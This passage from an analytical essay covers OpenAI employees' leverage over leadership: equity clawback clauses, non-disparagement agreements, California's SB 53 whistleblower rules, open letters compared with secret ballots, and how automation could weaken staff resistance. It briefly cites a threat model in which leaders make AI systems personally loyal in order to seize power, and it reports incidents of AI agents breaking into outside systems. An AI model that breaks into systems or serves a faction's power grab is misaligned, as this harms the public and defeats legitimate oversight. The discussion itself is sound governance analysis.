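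3. The founding documents of the company that held staff shares supported both threats. They gave OpenAI discretion over who could sell in a tender offer, and allowed it to cancel the vested shares of anyone it dismissed.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence in OpenAI's approach to safety, refused to sign. He was risking nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

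Piper's article appeared on 17 May 2024, the same week that Sutskever and Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, resigned. On 18 May, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he hadn't known about the provision. But he had signed the founding documents in April 2023, though he may not have read them closely. In an April 2025 court declaration quoted by Fortune (2025), former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about how much he knew. Markov worked for Anthropic by then, and eleven other former OpenAI employees joined the court brief that his declaration accompanied.

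On 23 May 2024 OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from the promise not to criticise the company, except where OpenAI had made the same promise in return, and removed the clause from its standard paperwork (NBC Los Angeles, 2024). It was less definite about tender offers, saying only that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price and that it didn't expect this to change. That July, whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements (ABC News, *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*).

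The agreements distorted what outsiders heard because they restricted criticism of OpenAI but not praise. Suppose 20 critical and 20 contented employees leave, and a quarter of each group would normally speak in public. Outsiders would then hear from five critics and five supporters. If the agreements silence four of those critics, outsiders hear from one critic and five supporters. The lack of public complaints from former staff before May 2024 is therefore very weak evidence that they thought well of Altman.

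They also made it riskier to leave. In November 2023, anyone who moved to Microsoft would have needed OpenAI's permission to sell their vested shares in a tender offer. This probably helps explain why the cost of replacing those shares was such a large part of that week's talks.

### "Right to Warn" and whistleblower law

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in June 2024. They argued that confidentiality agreements still kept them from raising concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because those laws protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks the employees feared weren't illegal. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI colleagues warn race for AI could lead to ‘human extinction’*.

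California has since partly addressed this complaint. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026 (Mayer Brown, 2025). AI developers may not use contracts or policies to stop protected employees from disclosing a catastrophic risk to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people with authority over them at the company, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California expands whistleblower retaliation protections for employees in the AI sector* (2025). The threshold is high, since the risk must be foreseeable and involve either death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage (Counsel Stack, *California § 1107*, 2025).

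Under SB 53, all employees are protected when they report lawbreaking, but only those whose work involves assessing or managing serious safety risks are protected when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, criticise this limit, and Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes it to late amendments. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says the law applies only to people with California employment contracts. It adds that a developer that fails to meet its duties under SB 53 is breaking the law, so any employee can report that failure with protection.

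SB 53 would have done little for the people who complained about Altman in 2023. Misleading the directors or setting executives against one another is not a catastrophic risk as the statute defines it, and may not be illegal. The law also doesn't protect employees who go to the press. In August 2026 Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to pass a federal law. They cited an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January, weeks after objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it had dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. The real reason for such a dismissal is very hard to prove, and other employees may decide not to risk speaking up.

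### A petition the leaders also signed

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the American government to help develop ways to slow AI progress if that became necessary. This was not a protest against management. Nolan reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) that senior executives also signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Axios reports in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that Altman said that week he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development.

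Most staff didn't sign the open letter. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) quotes a calculation, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that 9.8% signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. The OpenAI figure is probably too low, because LinkedIn shows more than twice as many employees as the 4,500 in Palazzolo's chart that month. By October, 394 OpenAI employees had signed, or about 9% of 4,500. In November 2023, 97% of OpenAI's staff signed the letter supporting Altman in a day. Senior leaders supported both letters, so their approval alone can't explain why nearly everyone signed in 2023, and the urgency of that week must have mattered a lot.

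A single employee can sometimes attract as much attention as a thousand signatories. In September 2026 a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, with a public warning about existential risk, went viral. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei then called on the industry to slow down, and that OpenAI promised to slow down and paused training of its most capable models. The order of events doesn't prove that the resignation or the July petition changed either company's policy, and incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems also became public that month.

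Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. They protested in an open letter to the company's safety oversight bodies (Dent, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, 2026). In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny leaking to the press and say they believed their contacts with outside safety organisations were part of their jobs. They also say the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is only their side of the dispute, and they were no longer there to see how colleagues reacted. But SB 53's list of those to whom staff may report doesn't include outside safety organisations, so employees who are unsure of OpenAI's rules have good reason to be cautious.

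The three ended with "OpenAI is nothing without its people", a sentence hundreds of employees had posted in November 2023 in support of Altman.

### A letter compared with a secret ballot

The number of signatures on a staff letter is an imperfect measure of opinion because colleagues and managers can see who has signed. People may sign to avoid standing out when managers support the letter, so the count exaggerates agreement. If managers oppose it, some may stay silent to protect their careers, and the count understates dissent. The share of signatories who withhold their names gives a rough idea of how risky they think it is to sign.

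| Letter | Signatories | Share who withheld their names |
|---|---|---|
| "Right to Warn", June 2024 | 13 | 46% |
| Amazon staff on the company's AI plans, November 2025 | More than 1,000 | 100% |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | 450 at an early count | About half |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | 1,134 at an early count | 24% |

The Amazon figure comes from *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter* (Paoli, 2025), the February figure from Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*, and the July figure from a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). Fewer people hid their names on the petition that senior leaders had signed, but organisers set different rules and may not have let everyone choose whether to be named.

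The organisers of an open letter also decide its wording. The organisers of "We Will Not Be Divided" didn't work for Google or OpenAI, so the employees who signed it were accepting someone else's demands. An employee who agrees with most of a letter can only sign all of it or none of it. For example, OpenAI's staff in 2023 could not use their letter to ask for both Altman's return and an independent inquiry, or to ask for a different chief executive.

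A staff count also leaves out people who have already left, who may be the ones who disagreed most. Former employees have sometimes organised separately. Goldman (2025) reports that nine of them were among more than 30 people who asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware in April 2025 to intervene in OpenAI's restructuring, which they feared would end the non-profit's control. The non-profit kept control, but former staff were only one of several groups that had pressed for this.

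A secret ballot would remove the pressure on staff to be seen supporting the right side. Suppose a company has 1,000 staff and the board has dismissed the chief executive. Privately, 400 want the leader back, 200 don't and 400 have no strong view. A public letter calling for the leader's return might be signed by 390 of the first group, 120 of the second and 360 of the third, or 87% of staff. In a secret ballot, if those with no strong view split evenly, 60% would vote for the leader's return. A board would probably still take 60% seriously, but it would have much more room to negotiate than with 87%.

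Even a secret ballot wouldn't show whether staff voted out of loyalty or out of fear for the company, or how many would resign. For that last number, the board would have to ask separately what staff would do if the decision stood, and people could still exaggerate to get their way.

A ballot would also take time to arrange, and someone has to write the question and decide who can vote. If the chief executive's allies do both, secrecy won't make the result fair. Anthropic already has a legal basis for some staff votes, because it gives employees shares that carry votes on "certain limited matters".

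### Automation and the power of staff

Staff have power because a leader needs them, and AI may reduce that need. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that leaders have always needed the cooperation of people who can refuse to take part in something they think is wrong. If AI systems do the work instead, a small group could act without persuading soldiers, officials or employees to help. The argument is mainly about seizing political power, but it also applies to a lab. A chief executive who needs 50 researchers for a dangerous project must convince all 50, any of whom might object, resign or tell the board, but with good enough AI the project might need only five.

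The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan in May 2026 said that, as automation reduces headcounts, it has already become harder for staff to mount the kind of resistance that ended Google's part in Maven.

Judging by OpenAI's own figures, the company probably still needs a lot of people, but this could change quickly. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), it estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. People chose which tasks to hand over and still had to deal with the failures, so these percentages don't show that OpenAI could manage with half its researchers. But a company whose training runs depend on a handful of engineers may soon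 depend on them less, at least for routine supervision.

The same change could make it harder for staff to rescue a dismissed chief executive. In the earlier example, the company needed 60 of its 100 employees, and if 30 early hires left, there was only about a 3% chance that enough of the other 70 would stay. If automation lets the company survive with 40 people, that chance rises to more than 99%, even if the 70 think no differently of one another. Staying is then worth almost $2m to each of them, compared with $1.2m for leaving. They have no financial reason to ask for the chief executive back, and the board can let the early hires go.

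This assumes that it doesn't matter which 40 people they are. If the lab comes to depend on the five people who direct its AI systems, those five can agree to leave in a single conversation, without a petition or a promise of jobs for hundreds of colleagues.

Whether a board gains from automation also depends on who controls the systems. They belong to the company, so a dismissed chief executive shouldn't be able to take them to Microsoft. But Davidson and colleagues also worry that leaders could make AI systems loyal to them personally. Even without doing that, a chief executive could give only close allies the highest level of access. To be able to dismiss the chief executive, a board therefore needs to know who can grant and withdraw access to the systems, and it needs someone independent of the chief executive who can do so on the day of the dismissal.
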